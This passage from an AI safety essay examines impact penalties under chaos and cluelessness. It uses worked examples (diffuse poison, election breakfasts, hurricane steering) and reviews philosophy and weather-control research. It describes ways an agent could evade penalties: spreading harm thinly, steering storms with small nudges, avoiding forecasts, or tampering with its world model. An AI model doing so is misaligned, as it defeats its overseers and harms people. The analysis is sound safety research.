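The designer has to state what I contains. If it contains only what the agent knows, the agent can lower its penalty by not reading the label on a chemical drum, so it should also include what the agent could easily find out. The probabilities also have to describe what the action causes, not what it is a sign of. Stacked sandbags, for example, are a sign that a flood may be coming, but they don't make one more likely. Armstrong and Levinstein use ordinary conditional probabilities for simplicity and mention that a causal version may be preferable.

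Here are three invented actions, each compared with doing nothing.

| Action | Largest rise in any one person's risk of death | Change in expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping a beam on a worker in plain view | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Releasing a weak poison over a city of a million | 0.00001 | 10 |
| Cooling a building, which changes the weather unpredictably | 0 | 0 |

The beam has a known victim. The poison creates a known risk to unknown people, and it is about eleven times as bad as the beam by expected deaths. The cooling will also lead to some deaths and prevent others, but nobody can estimate whether it raises or lowers any particular person's risk. So the answer to Arbital's question is no, because the agent can foresee the poison's harm even though it can't name a single victim.

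The answer would be yes under a rule that ignored every probability below some fixed threshold. *The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) gives a simple case against such rules. Suppose you are about to press a button that brings you a modest benefit and has a chance, just below the threshold, of killing one person. Then you learn that it has the same chance of killing a million people. Clearly you should think again, so the size of the risk you can ignore has to depend on how bad the outcome would be.

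### Ten deaths among eight thousand

Suppose about 8,000 of the city's million people die in an ordinary year, and the poison gives everyone an extra 1 in 100,000 risk of death. On average, the poison then causes 1,000,000 × 0.00001 = 10 extra deaths. If we treat the yearly count as a Poisson variable, which suits many independent, unlikely events, its standard deviation is √8,000, or about 89. The poison raises the average by about a ninth of that.

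| What the designer compares | Difference the poison makes |
|---|---|
| Each person's risk of death | 0.00001 |
| The probability of any one exact death count | 0.0003 at most |
| The whole distribution of death counts (total variation distance) | 0.045 |
| Expected deaths | 10 |

Someone who saw only the year's death count could guess whether the agent had released the poison and be right about 52% of the time. Knowing who had died wouldn't help, since everyone faces the same risk. A penalty on the largest single change therefore almost entirely misses the ten deaths. The total variation distance is also small, a twentieth of the 0.9 for aiming a hurricane at one of ten coasts.

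Measures based on undetectability do no better. One of Armstrong and Levinstein's versions counts an AI as detected when the evidence is expected to favour its presence by more than ten to one. If the AI released the same poison every year and the only evidence was yearly death counts, it would be detected after about 184 years and 1,840 extra deaths. Blood tests might find the poison much sooner, but they would find a harmless dye just as quickly.

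An agent could also lower these measures by spreading the poison over more people. If ten million people each face a tenth of the original risk, the poison still kills ten of them on average, but the total variation distance between the death counts falls from 0.045 to about 0.014.

A realised comparison has the noise problem again. If chaos eventually redraws everyone's fate independently, then about 15,900 people will die in one future and survive in the other, whether or not the agent releases any poison. The poison adds ten. (This overstates the noise somewhat, because many people who are already seriously ill would die in both futures.)

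Expected deaths show the harm however thinly the agent spreads it. An agent that knows the toxicology can calculate them easily by multiplying the risk by the population. If it instead simulated whole years with and without the poison, it would need about 16,000 pairs of simulations to estimate the ten deaths with a standard error of one death.

The drawback is that the designer has to specify that deaths matter. The designer also has to specify how much, because rescaling can hide them again. Suppose an attainable-utility agent has one auxiliary goal for each resident's survival. The changes in its scores add up to 10, but dividing by the total score of about 992,000 leaves 0.00001, which is too little to deter the agent unless β is enormous. Still, specifying that deaths matter takes far less work than describing everything people value.

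### Breakfast on election day

The poison does harm through many tiny changes, but a single tiny change can decide a close election. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on election day. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits, and partly for that reason votes for Alice instead of Bob, which makes Alice the winner. They argue that this shouldn't count as high impact, since all sorts of minor things could have swung an election that close. They use the example to motivate comparing probabilities, because what matters is which changes one could have predicted in advance.

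In Filan's test case, a voter named Charlie would eat apricots and vote for Alice if there were no AI. Charlie would prefer biscuits, an ordinary breakfast, but would vote for Bob after eating them. Filan thinks Armstrong and Levinstein would favour serving the biscuits, but is not so sure, because an agent allowed to decide many close calls could put a lot of selection pressure on important features of the world. Filan expects most impact penalties to make the AI serve apricots.

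Much of this disagreement depends on what the AI knows. If it can't tell how breakfast affects the vote, Bob's chance of winning is the same with either dish, and the biscuits incur no penalty. If it knows that biscuits will elect Bob, serving them changes that chance from 0 to 1. Armstrong and Levinstein's reason is then much weaker. A traffic jam could also have swung the election, but accidental traffic jams wouldn't favour the same party in every close race, as an AI with this knowledge could.

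An AI that served breakfast in a hundred close races could do something like that. Suppose each party would win 50 of the races on average, and each carefully chosen breakfast raises Bob's party's chance of winning that race from 50% to 55%. The total variation distance is only 0.05 for each race but about 0.38 for the total number of seats, and Bob's party gains five seats on average. As with the poison, a penalty computed separately for each case can miss a large effect.

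The AI could instead serve all the voters their favourite breakfast and ignore the politics. Over many races this would help each party about equally often, so the policy as a whole has no foreseeable effect on the number of seats. But many of those breakfasts would still have a large effect if each were judged separately, using everything the AI knows. A designer who agrees with Armstrong and Levinstein can therefore judge the policy by what the AI knew before it learned about particular voters, while one who shares Filan's worry would judge each breakfast separately and accept that some voters won't get their favourite.

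Filan also describes a stranger variant from Armstrong. The AI can cook a normal breakfast, after which Charlie votes for Norman, or a "mega-breakfast", after which Charlie votes for Meg. The mega-breakfast is tastier and more nutritious than any existing breakfast, and only this AI can make it. Filan instinctively thinks, with some uncertainty, that the AI should cook the normal breakfast. Filan thinks this implies that apricots were right in the original case.

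The penalty can treat the two cases differently if the baseline is an ordinary cook instead of no AI. Suppose such a cook would serve apricots or biscuits with equal probability. Bob's baseline chance of winning is then 0.5, and either dish changes it by 0.5, so the penalty gives the AI no reason to prefer apricots. But no ordinary cook can make a mega-breakfast, so cooking one changes Meg's chance from 0 to 1, while a normal breakfast leaves it at 0. With a large enough β, the AI serves Charlie biscuits in the original case and a normal breakfast in the variant.

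### The bandit and the bednets

Moral philosophers have argued about unforeseeable effects for much longer than AI researchers have. James Lenman's *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) uses them against consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on how good its consequences are. Shiller quotes Lenman's best-known example in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*. Around 100 BC, a bandit raids a village in what is now southern Germany and, on a whim, spares a pregnant woman named Angie. If Angie was an ancestor of Hitler, then Hitler's victims are also, in a sense, victims of the bandit's decision to spare her.

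Most acts that affect who is born have enormous consequences of this kind, and we can foresee only a tiny part of the total. Lenman concludes that consequentialism can't guide us. He thinks we should ordinarily not treat such invisible effects as a moral concern.

Greaves argues that an act's effects neither fade over time nor cancel out. They don't fade because one changed birth leads to more changed births. And if an act has 10,000 equally large effects, each as likely to be good as bad, the number of good effects will typically differ from the number of bad ones by about 80. So nobody can be much more than 50% confident that helping an old lady across the road will turn out better than not helping.

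But people can still choose by expected value. Helping her might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but it is equally plausible that not helping her would. These possibilities cancel out in expected value, so helping her is the better choice because of the effects we can foresee. Greaves calls this kind of ignorance simple cluelessness. The same cancellation is why harmless cooling has a Δ of 0.

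This reasoning depends on a principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. Lenman objects that the principle contradicts itself. When we know only that a book's cover has a single colour, the principle seems to make the probability of red one half if the options are "red" and "not red", but much lower if we list the colours separately. Greaves answers that this refutes only an unrestricted version, and that medical statistics would be unworkable without some version of the principle. Elinor Mason argues in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) that practical rationality requires the principle, though she doesn't think it has an independent defence.

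Impact penalties depend on it somewhat less, because chance and mixing push probabilities together on their own. Shiller illustrates this with two coins, one biased 98% toward heads and the other 98% toward tails. Each time a coin lands against its bias, we switch to the other. After a hundred tosses, the chance of heads is about 50.8% if we started with the heads coin and 49.2% if we started with the tails coin. Shiller argues that history scrambles the effects of routine acts in a similar way, so that sparing Angie changed which people were born but hardly changed the odds of a twentieth-century genocide. Shiller assumes that nature contains real chance, but an agent uncertain about the intervening events can reason in the same way.

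But a small change in probability isn't always a small harm. An act that raises the chance of a genocide with a million victims by 0.00001 adds ten expected deaths, as many as the poison does.

Greaves calls the harder kind complex cluelessness. It arises when there are real reasons on both sides and nobody knows how to weigh them. For example, giving out bednets against malaria saves children's lives, but it also changes the size of the population. That change could do good or harm, and its effect might be larger than the direct benefit of the nets. The reasons on each side aren't symmetric, so the principle of indifference doesn't apply. Greaves explores the idea that a rational person in this situation has a set of probability functions instead of a single one.

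An impact penalty then has no single Δ to use. Suppose some defensible models predict that a bednet programme will prevent 50 deaths in the long run, and others predict that it will cause 30. A penalty on the highest estimate of harm would discourage the programme, along with most other ambitious work. A penalty on the lowest estimate would ignore any harm that even one defensible model did not predict. Averaging the estimates would hide the disagreement. An agent could instead show people the range and let them decide, which fits Arbital's suggestion of using an impact measure to alert operators to large effects.

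*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's division fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves thinks. Joanna Burch-Brown is more optimistic in *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014), arguing on statistical grounds that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even though we can't trace the distant results of a single act. Her argument gives some support to judging an agent's breakfast policy as a whole.

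### Why ordinary errands might be wrong

MacAskill and Mogensen think unforeseeable effects are an even bigger problem for non-consequentialists, who usually hold that reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons to give an equal benefit, and that doing harm is worse than allowing it.

A drive to the supermarket slightly delays other people and so changes which children are born. Those children and their descendants will cause some fatal car accidents and prevent others, perhaps thousands of each over time. The driver has no reason to expect the drive to cause more deaths than it prevents, but if causing a death counts for more than preventing one, the deaths it prevents don't make up for the deaths it causes. The same reasoning applies to every other errand, which implies that we should do as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen call this the paralysis argument. They think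 its conclusion is absurd and ask which assumption to reject.

They compare this to rolling a pair of magic dice in a sealed box. Anyone who rolls the dice gets a dollar. A low total saves a stranger's life and a high total kills a stranger, and nobody knows enough about the dice to say which is more likely. On standard non-consequentialist views, rolling the dice would be wrong. In their view, chaos theory is a distraction here, because small causes can have large effects in systems that aren't chaotic, and the timing of conception is sensitive enough to small causes for their argument to work.

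The arithmetic is much like that of an impact penalty. Suppose an act will cause n deaths and prevent n others, and nobody can tell in advance who will die and who will be saved.

| Way of counting | Total charge for the act |
|---|---|
| Each death caused counts w times as much as a death prevented | (w − 1)n |
| Only losses count, one future at a time | n |
| Changes in either direction count, one future at a time | 2n |
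| Change in expected deaths | 0 |

If w is 2 and n is 1,000, the drive counts as badly as losing 1,000 benefits, and getting groceries can't outweigh that. Every method except the last prevents good and bad changes from fully cancelling, so the total against an action grows with the number of its unpredictable effects. Inaction escapes this in ethics because a person who sits still merely allows what happens, and under an impact penalty because the no-op is the baseline. But moral reasons against harm have no maximum, so murder remains worse than driving, while an impact penalty that has reached its maximum treats them alike.

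### Replies to the paralysis argument

Lenman would reply that we should ignore unforeseeable effects. MacAskill and Mogensen answer with the example of a button that might kill a million people. But the definition of Δ doesn't need a probability threshold, because it counts every change in probability, however small, and leaves out only effects that are equally likely either way.

Another reply is to judge an act by how it changes each person's prospects. As far as anyone can tell, the drive improves the driver's prospects and makes nobody's worse, so nobody has grounds to object to it. The poison fails this test because it makes everyone's prospects slightly worse. The test in effect averages each person's chances before checking for harm, whereas the paralysis argument gives each possible harm its extra weight before averaging.

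MacAskill and Mogensen reject this reply because of a case adapted from the philosopher Frances Kamm. A town considers buying an ambulance whose software will run over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save a larger number of patients on board. Everyone in the town may be safer with it, yet buying it seems wrong. An impact penalty could assess the purchase and the drive separately. Buying the ambulance lowers everyone's risk, and the victim is still unknown. Once a pedestrian is in the road, the victim is known, and a penalty that compares driving on with stopping at that moment would count the death.

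One could also dispute that the driver does any harm. *Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* includes the suggestion that the duty not to harm concerns outcomes that we make more likely, not every event that depends on what we did. In its example, your mother's schoolteacher didn't cause your birth in the relevant sense, though your parents' marriage did. This fits the definition of Δ well, but MacAskill and Mogensen describe a case that it handles badly. An arms trader can sell weapons to a brutal dictator, and if the trader refuses, a competitor will make the sale. The sale barely changes the probability of any murder, so its Δ is close to 0, but most people think the trader should refuse. A penalty on foreseeable effects therefore needs a separate rule against taking part in harm that would happen anyway.

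MacAskill and Mogensen's own solution is to accept a very demanding duty to improve the long-run future. An act aimed at reducing the risk of human extinction, for instance, can have expected long-term benefits that outweigh its unpredictable harms. Whatever its merits for people, this solution is a poor model for a low-impact agent, because it would excuse only actions meant to change the long-run future.

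Designers of impact penalties can take something simpler from the reply about prospects, which is to let chances cancel within one person's life but not between people. For a list of people i, the penalty would be

H = Σᵢ max(P(i dies | a, I) − P(i dies | no-op, I), 0)

This is close to relative reachability with one goal for each person's survival, but without dividing by the number of goals. H is 0 for harmless cooling and 10 for the poison. If an agent knowingly runs over one person to save five, expected deaths fall by four, but H is still 1. If a vaccine carries a small risk for everyone and prevents a larger one, H is 0, because each person is safer with it.

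H works less well for people who aren't born yet. If an agent buries a poison that will leak in a hundred years, the agent can't list the victims, because its actions affect who will be alive then. The designer could instead count expected poisonings in each future year. But in a plain count of deaths, the deaths the agent prevents can again cancel out those it causes, so the designer would have to count deaths from the agent's poison separately.

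## Agents that can predict or steer chaotic systems

An agent that can't predict storms can't use them to harm anyone deliberately, so a penalty can ignore its accidental effects on the weather. An agent that forecasts better might choose those effects, which leads to Krakovna's dilemma. If the penalty counts butterfly effects, no action is low-impact, but if it exempts them, an AI can deliberately cause harm through them. How much this matters depends on whose forecasts the penalty uses and how well anyone can steer a chaotic system.

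### Whose forecasts the penalty uses

Suppose again that a storm will hit one of ten coasts, each with probability 0.1, while an agent cools a data centre. The agent can run the fans on any of a hundred schedules, all of which cool the building equally well. Each schedule disturbs the air a little differently, which changes where the storm goes, and only the agent, which has perfect forecasts, can predict the coast each one leads to. It could almost certainly find a schedule that sends the storm to coast 3, and nobody else could tell that schedule from the others.

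The table gives the average total variation distance from doing nothing.

| How the agent picks a schedule | Each act, by the agent's own forecast | Each act, by a weaker forecaster | The whole policy, judged before anyone sees the weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same one | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Whichever sends the storm to coast 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

A penalty based on the agent's own forecasts counts deliberate steering, even if the agent splits it into small nudges. Under the stepwise baseline, each nudge raises the probability that the storm hits coast 3, compared with doing nothing. New observations also change that probability, but the agent expects those changes to average zero. To get from 0.1 to 1, the nudges must therefore add 0.9 on average, for example in thirty steps of 0.03. A weaker forecaster would score every nudge as 0 and attribute the storm's arrival at coast 3 to chance.

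However, a penalty based on the agent's own forecasts also counts accidental effects. In nine cases out of ten, a perfect forecaster would foresee that its usual schedule will move the storm. With a hundred schedules to choose from, it could easily find one that leaves a single storm on its original course. With ten storms, it would need about ten billion schedules to have a good chance of finding one that leaves them all on course.

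The two agents differ only in the last column. Judging a whole policy requires knowing how the agent makes its choices, but not being able to predict the weather. Similarly, a weak chess player can predict that a grandmaster will beat a beginner without predicting a single move. If the agent forecast the right coast only 40% of the time, the distance for the aiming policy would fall from 0.9 to 0.3.

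### Turning Fiona into Sandy

In a simulation, researchers redirected a hurricane by making small, carefully chosen changes to the atmosphere two days earlier, though nobody can steer a storm by choosing when to run fans.

In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) searched for a starting state of the atmosphere, close to the real one, that would give Hurricane Fiona a track like Hurricane Sandy's. Fiona travelled north over the Atlantic in September 2022 and came ashore in Nova Scotia, while Sandy turned west in 2012 and struck the East Coast of the United States. They used NeuralGCM, a weather model that combines physical equations with a neural network. The model can calculate how a change in any starting value would alter the forecast, so the search doesn't have to rely on trial and error.

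Hakim and Agrawal gave each forecast a score with three parts. The main part measured how far the forecast was from very low pressure at a point near Sandy's landfall. The second part grew with the size of the changes to the starting state. The third part, which kept noise from building up, grew with how abruptly the simulated atmosphere moved in its first hour. A computer then adjusted the starting state a thousand times, each time in the direction that lowered the score.

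Without the changes, the simulated storm was near Nova Scotia with a central pressure of 976 hectopascals. The changes made it turn sharply west and reach the target at 919 hectopascals. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, and Sandy's minimum was 940. When Hakim and Agrawal made the penalty on large changes five times heavier, the simulated storm was about as strong as Sandy. The same method also produced Sandy-like storms from four other hurricanes.

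These changes were small by the standards of weather, but far larger than any a butterfly or an air conditioner makes. They lowered Fiona's starting pressure by 8 hectopascals, and that of the other four storms by 0 to 4. The search could alter winds and temperatures anywhere in the model, but not moisture. Most of the effect came from changes outside the hurricane, which weakened a trough in the jet stream and moved it slightly west, so that it later merged with the storm. Changes outside the hurricane's region alone produced a storm of 954 hectopascals near the target. Changes inside it mainly delayed Fiona's move north.

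The pattern of the changes mattered more than their size. Hakim and Agrawal also ran the model from 1,000 starting states with random temperature changes of about the same average size, and none produced a storm close to the target. This fits the idea behind probability comparisons, which is that a disturbance hardly changes the odds of a particular disaster unless it is aimed, in which case it can change them greatly.

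Hakim and Agrawal call it a major weakness that the model's grid was too coarse to resolve the hurricane's core, and they don't know how this affected the results. Finer versions of NeuralGCM gave a slightly weaker storm in nearly the same place, but nobody has tried the altered starting states in a detailed physics-based model. The method also doesn't estimate how likely such a storm is. The trough in the altered forecast was about as cold as any that weather balloons have recorded over Virginia at that time of year.

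An agent trying to do this in the real world would face two further obstacles. It would lack the exact data that the search had on its simulated atmosphere, and it couldn't edit the atmosphere directly as the search did, because no machine can reshape a jet-stream trough overnight.

### Controlling chaos with small nudges

An agent could steer a chaotic system with much smaller changes if it kept making them. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke showed in *Controlling Chaos* (1990) how small, repeated adjustments can make chaotic motion regular. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) explains that a chaotic system typically contains infinitely many repeating paths, all of them unstable. The system keeps passing close to these paths and drifting away. A controller picks one path, waits until the system comes near it, and then makes small corrections to keep the system there.

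The logistic map shows how little force steering a chaotic system can take. Suppose a controller wants to hold x at 0.75, where small errors double at each step. If x is 0.751, raising the 4 in 4x(1 − x) by about 0.3%, to 4.0107, for one step brings x back to 0.75. But the controller has to wait until x is close to 0.75, and an uncontrolled map comes within 0.001 of that value only about once in 680 steps.

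The controller also needs accurate and frequent measurements. If it measures x with an error of 0.00001, each correction leaves an error of about 0.00002. After six missed corrections in a row, the error exceeds 0.001, and small adjustments may no longer be enough. But the controller only has to predict one step ahead. Ott and colleagues' method doesn't need the system's equations, because it can reconstruct the motion from past measurements. It has worked in the laboratory on a magnetic ribbon, an electrical circuit, a laser, a loop of heated fluid and a chemical reaction.

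In *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, Miyoshi and Sun (2022) tried a related approach on Lorenz's three-equation weather model. A path in this model circles one of two wings and switches between them at irregular times. The controller had to keep the path on one wing using only noisy measurements. It ran three forecasts from slightly different starting points, and if any of them switched wings, it nudged the real path. It took the direction of the nudges from the difference between a forecast that switched and one that didn't.

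With nudges of 0.05, about 3.5% of the typical measurement error, this worked in 39 of 40 trials. Nudges of 0.02 worked in only 2 trials, and nudges of 0.5 in 21. Random nudges were ineffective. Forecasts shorter than about two and a half circuits rarely gave the controller enough warning. The 0.05 nudges were also less tiny than the comparison with measurement error suggests, since each was nearly 9% of the distance the controlled path moved in a step, and the controller might apply seven of them between one measurement and the next.

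Weather is much harder to control. *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (Sawada, Minamide and colleagues, 2025) simulated an idealised cyclone on a 5-kilometre grid. Every hour for three days, the controller used 100 forecasts to find where removing water vapour near the sea surface would weaken the storm. The best places were about 250 kilometres from the centre, and they moved as the storm evolved. The controller had only noisy measurements and planned only an hour ahead, yet the cyclone weakened in every experiment except the one that allowed the fewest changes.

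The area treated at once could be under 1,000 square kilometres, whereas some earlier proposals needed about 100,000. But within that area the controller removed an amount of vapour equivalent to a 25–50% cut in evaporation, and it had hourly wind, temperature and humidity readings every 10 kilometres. Sawada and colleagues say they haven't shown that cyclones are controllable.

Attempts to modify real storms have had little success. Project Stormfury, an American programme that ran from 1962 to 1981, dropped silver iodide into hurricanes but did not establish any robust effect. Japan now has a research programme that aims to reduce the intensity of heavy rain by 2050, according to *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026).

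### Is there a fixed limit to forecasting?

Steering by a single act, such as choosing a fan schedule and then waiting, requires a forecast that stays accurate until the harm occurs. In the logistic map, better measurement always extends the forecast. Palmer argues that it helps less in the atmosphere, because errors in small features grow faster than errors in large ones. Errors in the position of a large storm double about every three days, errors in individual clouds double faster, and errors in the turbulence inside the clouds double faster still.

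Suppose a forecast is good for seven days, and the forecaster halves the size of the model's grid cells. The remaining errors are in smaller features and grow twice as fast, so the improvement adds only three and a half days. Halving the cells again adds one and three-quarter days. Infinitely many halvings would extend the forecast to only 7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 14 days. On this argument, no forecaster with any uncertainty could predict the details of the weather beyond about two weeks. Nobody has proved that the equations of fluid motion impose such a limit.

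Vonich and Hakim (2025) dispute the limit on how far ahead weather can be predicted in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. For 732 starting times in 2020, they adjusted the starting state of GraphCast, an AI weather model, until its forecast matched the weather that followed. This cut the error at ten days by 86% on average. In a subset of 61 cases that they matched over 32 days, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and kept some skill for 33. Vonich and Hakim suggest that fast-growing errors in small features may have only a weak effect on large weather systems.

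Vonich and Hakim's result shows that such starting states exist for GraphCast, but they could find them only by using the later weather, and they don't claim to know how to find them in advance. Much of the gain also seems to come from compensating for GraphCast's own flaws. When they gave the same starting states to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. When they made tiny random changes to GraphCast's starting states, the differences eventually doubled about once a day. At that rate, measurements a thousand times better would extend forecasts by only about ten days, so long forecasts remain extremely demanding even if Palmer is wrong about a fixed limit.

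### What chaos rules out for any intelligence

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, apply the same reasoning to an agent with unlimited computing power. Quantum effects and heat would still limit how precisely the agent could measure the world. It could predict the statistics of many chaotic systems better than people do, but even these forecasts would fail in systems whose statistics also change unpredictably.

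AI Impacts argues against a familiar kind of story in which a boxed AI says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice, setting off a chain of events that ends in the AI's takeover. Chaos would make some step in the chain unpredictable to anyone. Heninger (2023) gives pinball as a simpler example. Each bounce off a disk multiplies the uncertainty in the ball's position by about five, so an uncertainty the size of an atom grows to the size of a disk after 12 bounces.

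A commenter on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* objected that the game's unpredictability shows much less about skill than it seems to. Good players avoid the chaotic parts of the table by catching the ball on a flipper and aiming it up a ramp that returns it to them. The commenter also argued that fast reactions can make up for poor predictions, as in fusion reactors, where quick control systems hold a chaotic plasma in place. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* similarly accepts the limits on prediction but denies that they would stop an AI from outsmarting people.

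Both sides have a point, because they're talking about different abilities. Chaos rules out setting off a distant disaster with one well-chosen remark, but an agent could still steer a chaotic system by watching it closely and correcting it repeatedly. For the weather, that would take many sensors and a way to act on the air or sea near the storm, and a penalty or a human overseer would be much more likely to detect such equipment than an odd fan schedule. Other chaotic systems may be easier to steer, because an agent that trades in a market or talks to millions of people already has both measurements and a way to act.

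### AI weather models without a butterfly effect

So far the agent's forecasts have been either good or explicit about their uncertainty, but they could also be wrong about how quickly small errors grow in a chaotic system. In 2023 the atmospheric scientists Tobias Selz and George Craig tested whether Pangu-Weather reproduces the butterfly effect. According to Palmer, they reduced the usual uncertainty in the starting state by a factor of 1,000. The small errors that remained grew very quickly in a physics-based model but not in Pangu-Weather. Sidik (2023) explains in *AI meets its match* that this hardly affects everyday forecasts, because current measurement errors are large enough to make the butterfly effect negligible by comparison.

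*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examined four newer AI models that each produce a range of possible forecasts. In all four, errors spread from small features to larger ones, as they should, but the models still struggled to reproduce the fast early growth of small errors. The failure was clearest in the version of NeuralGCM that produces many forecasts. At a scale of about 400 kilometres, its forecasts began with less than a tenth of the expected spread and never caught up. The other three models started with about the right spread at that scale, so they had little room to show growth there. The test covered only one five-day period.

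Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace the missing butterfly effect to training data that leave out small, fast features. In a simple simulated system, networks trained only on the slow, large-scale variables at long intervals had no butterfly effect. Networks of the same design trained on the full data showed something close to it, but their forecasts of the large scales were about seven times worse. Pangu-Weather showed the same trade-off. The version that predicts in 24-hour steps stayed useful for 9.3 days, while errors grew much faster in the one-hour version, which stayed useful for only 2.0 days.

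An agent whose model lacks a butterfly effect would underestimate its own butterfly effects, so a realised comparison might seem to work until the agent acquired a more accurate model. Under a probability comparison, the agent might instead be too sure of where a nudge will send a storm. It could expect to move a hurricane harmlessly out to sea but send it somewhere nobody can predict. The Fiona result should be treated with the same caution, because Hassanzadeh and colleagues list NeuralGCM among the models that lack a butterfly effect.

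### Reasons to stay ignorant

If the penalty depends on what the agent believes, the agent can gain from knowing less. Suppose it has only one way to cool the data centre, cooling earns 10 points, and β is 20. Without a storm forecast, the agent thinks cooling won't change any coast's odds of being hit, so it cools the building and earns all 10 points. With a perfect forecast, it learns nine times out of ten that cooling would move the storm. The penalty is then 20, so it does nothing. On average it earns 1 point with the forecast and 10 without it, so it would give up as much as 9 points to avoid seeing it.

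Some of this ignorance is harmless, because an agent that never sees the forecast can't use it to aim the storm, but the agent also loses the chance to avoid a disaster it could have foreseen. It would be worse if the agent used a good forecast to choose a schedule, then deleted the forecast or altered its world model before calculating the penalty. The attack on coast 3 would then count as an accident. Naiff and Goel assume in a footnote that the agent doesn't tamper with its world model in this way. They compare the problem to reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that determines its reward.

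A designer can make this harder by calculating the penalty from everything the agent used to make its choice. If the calculation also includes what the agent could easily have found out, the agent gains nothing by avoiding that information. But if good storm forecasts are easy to get, including them brings back the penalty of 0.9 for ordinary cooling.

If the penalty is based on the whole policy, judged in advance, an agent that always uses the same schedule incurs no penalty whether or not it reads the forecast, so it has no reason to avoid reading it. But the agent could then read that today's cooling will send a storm into a city and go ahead anyway, since over many storms its policy doesn't favour any coast. A designer could add a rule against going ahead when the agent foresees serious harm, but this would again give the agent a reason to avoid the forecast.

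### Possible remedies

Krakovna's suggestion of limiting how well the agent models its effects prevents steering only if the agent also plans with the limited model. If it plans with a detailed model and a crude one calculates the penalty, it can steer without penalty. Even a crude model may allow some steering. The model that turned Fiona into Sandy had grid cells roughly 300 kilometres across, too coarse to show the middle of a hurricane. To prevent the agent from aiming storms, a designer might have to leave the weather out of its model entirely, which would be acceptable for a cooling system but not for an agent that plans flights.

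Filan was more hopeful about looking inside the agent to see whether it is deliberately optimising for some part of the world that it shouldn't care about. This would distinguish an agent that picks a fan schedule out of habit from one that picks it to make a storm hit coast 3, even if nobody else can predict the storm. It would also provide the knowledge needed to judge a whole policy. Filan thought this might first require philosophical progress on what it means for a thought to refer to something, and a better understanding of optimisation. Watching only the results is a poor substitute. Three storms in a row hitting coast 3 would be strong evidence of steering, since this would happen by chance only once in a thousand times, but the evidence would come after the harm.

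In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt propose removing the agent's incentive to steer a system, rather than penalizing its impact. The designer draws a diagram of what causes what and marks parts of the world as delicate. Training then rewards the agent only for effects on its score that don't pass through the delicate parts. If the weather is marked as delicate, the agent gets credit for cooling a building with fans, but not for cooling it by changing the climate or sending hurricanes at industrial nations. The agent may still disturb the air by accident, but the method has no impact penalty for such disturbances to saturate.

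This suits chaotic systems well, because an agent that isn't trying to steer the weather leaves the odds of a disaster almost unchanged. The designer also doesn't need to know the exact weather that would have occurred without the agent, because a realistic spread of possible weather is enough to work out the agent's expected reward.

But the method makes the agent indifferent to the weather, so if the cheapest way to cool the building released a gas that predictably made storms worse, the agent would have no reason to avoid it. An impact penalty on foreseeable effects could give it one. The designer also has to know which paths to mark. If the diagram leaves out a way the agent gains from storms, such as through a market that responds to them, the agent would still have a reason to steer them. And if the agent's task is to change the weather, for example by making it rain on dry farmland,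 the designer can't exclude the path through the weather.
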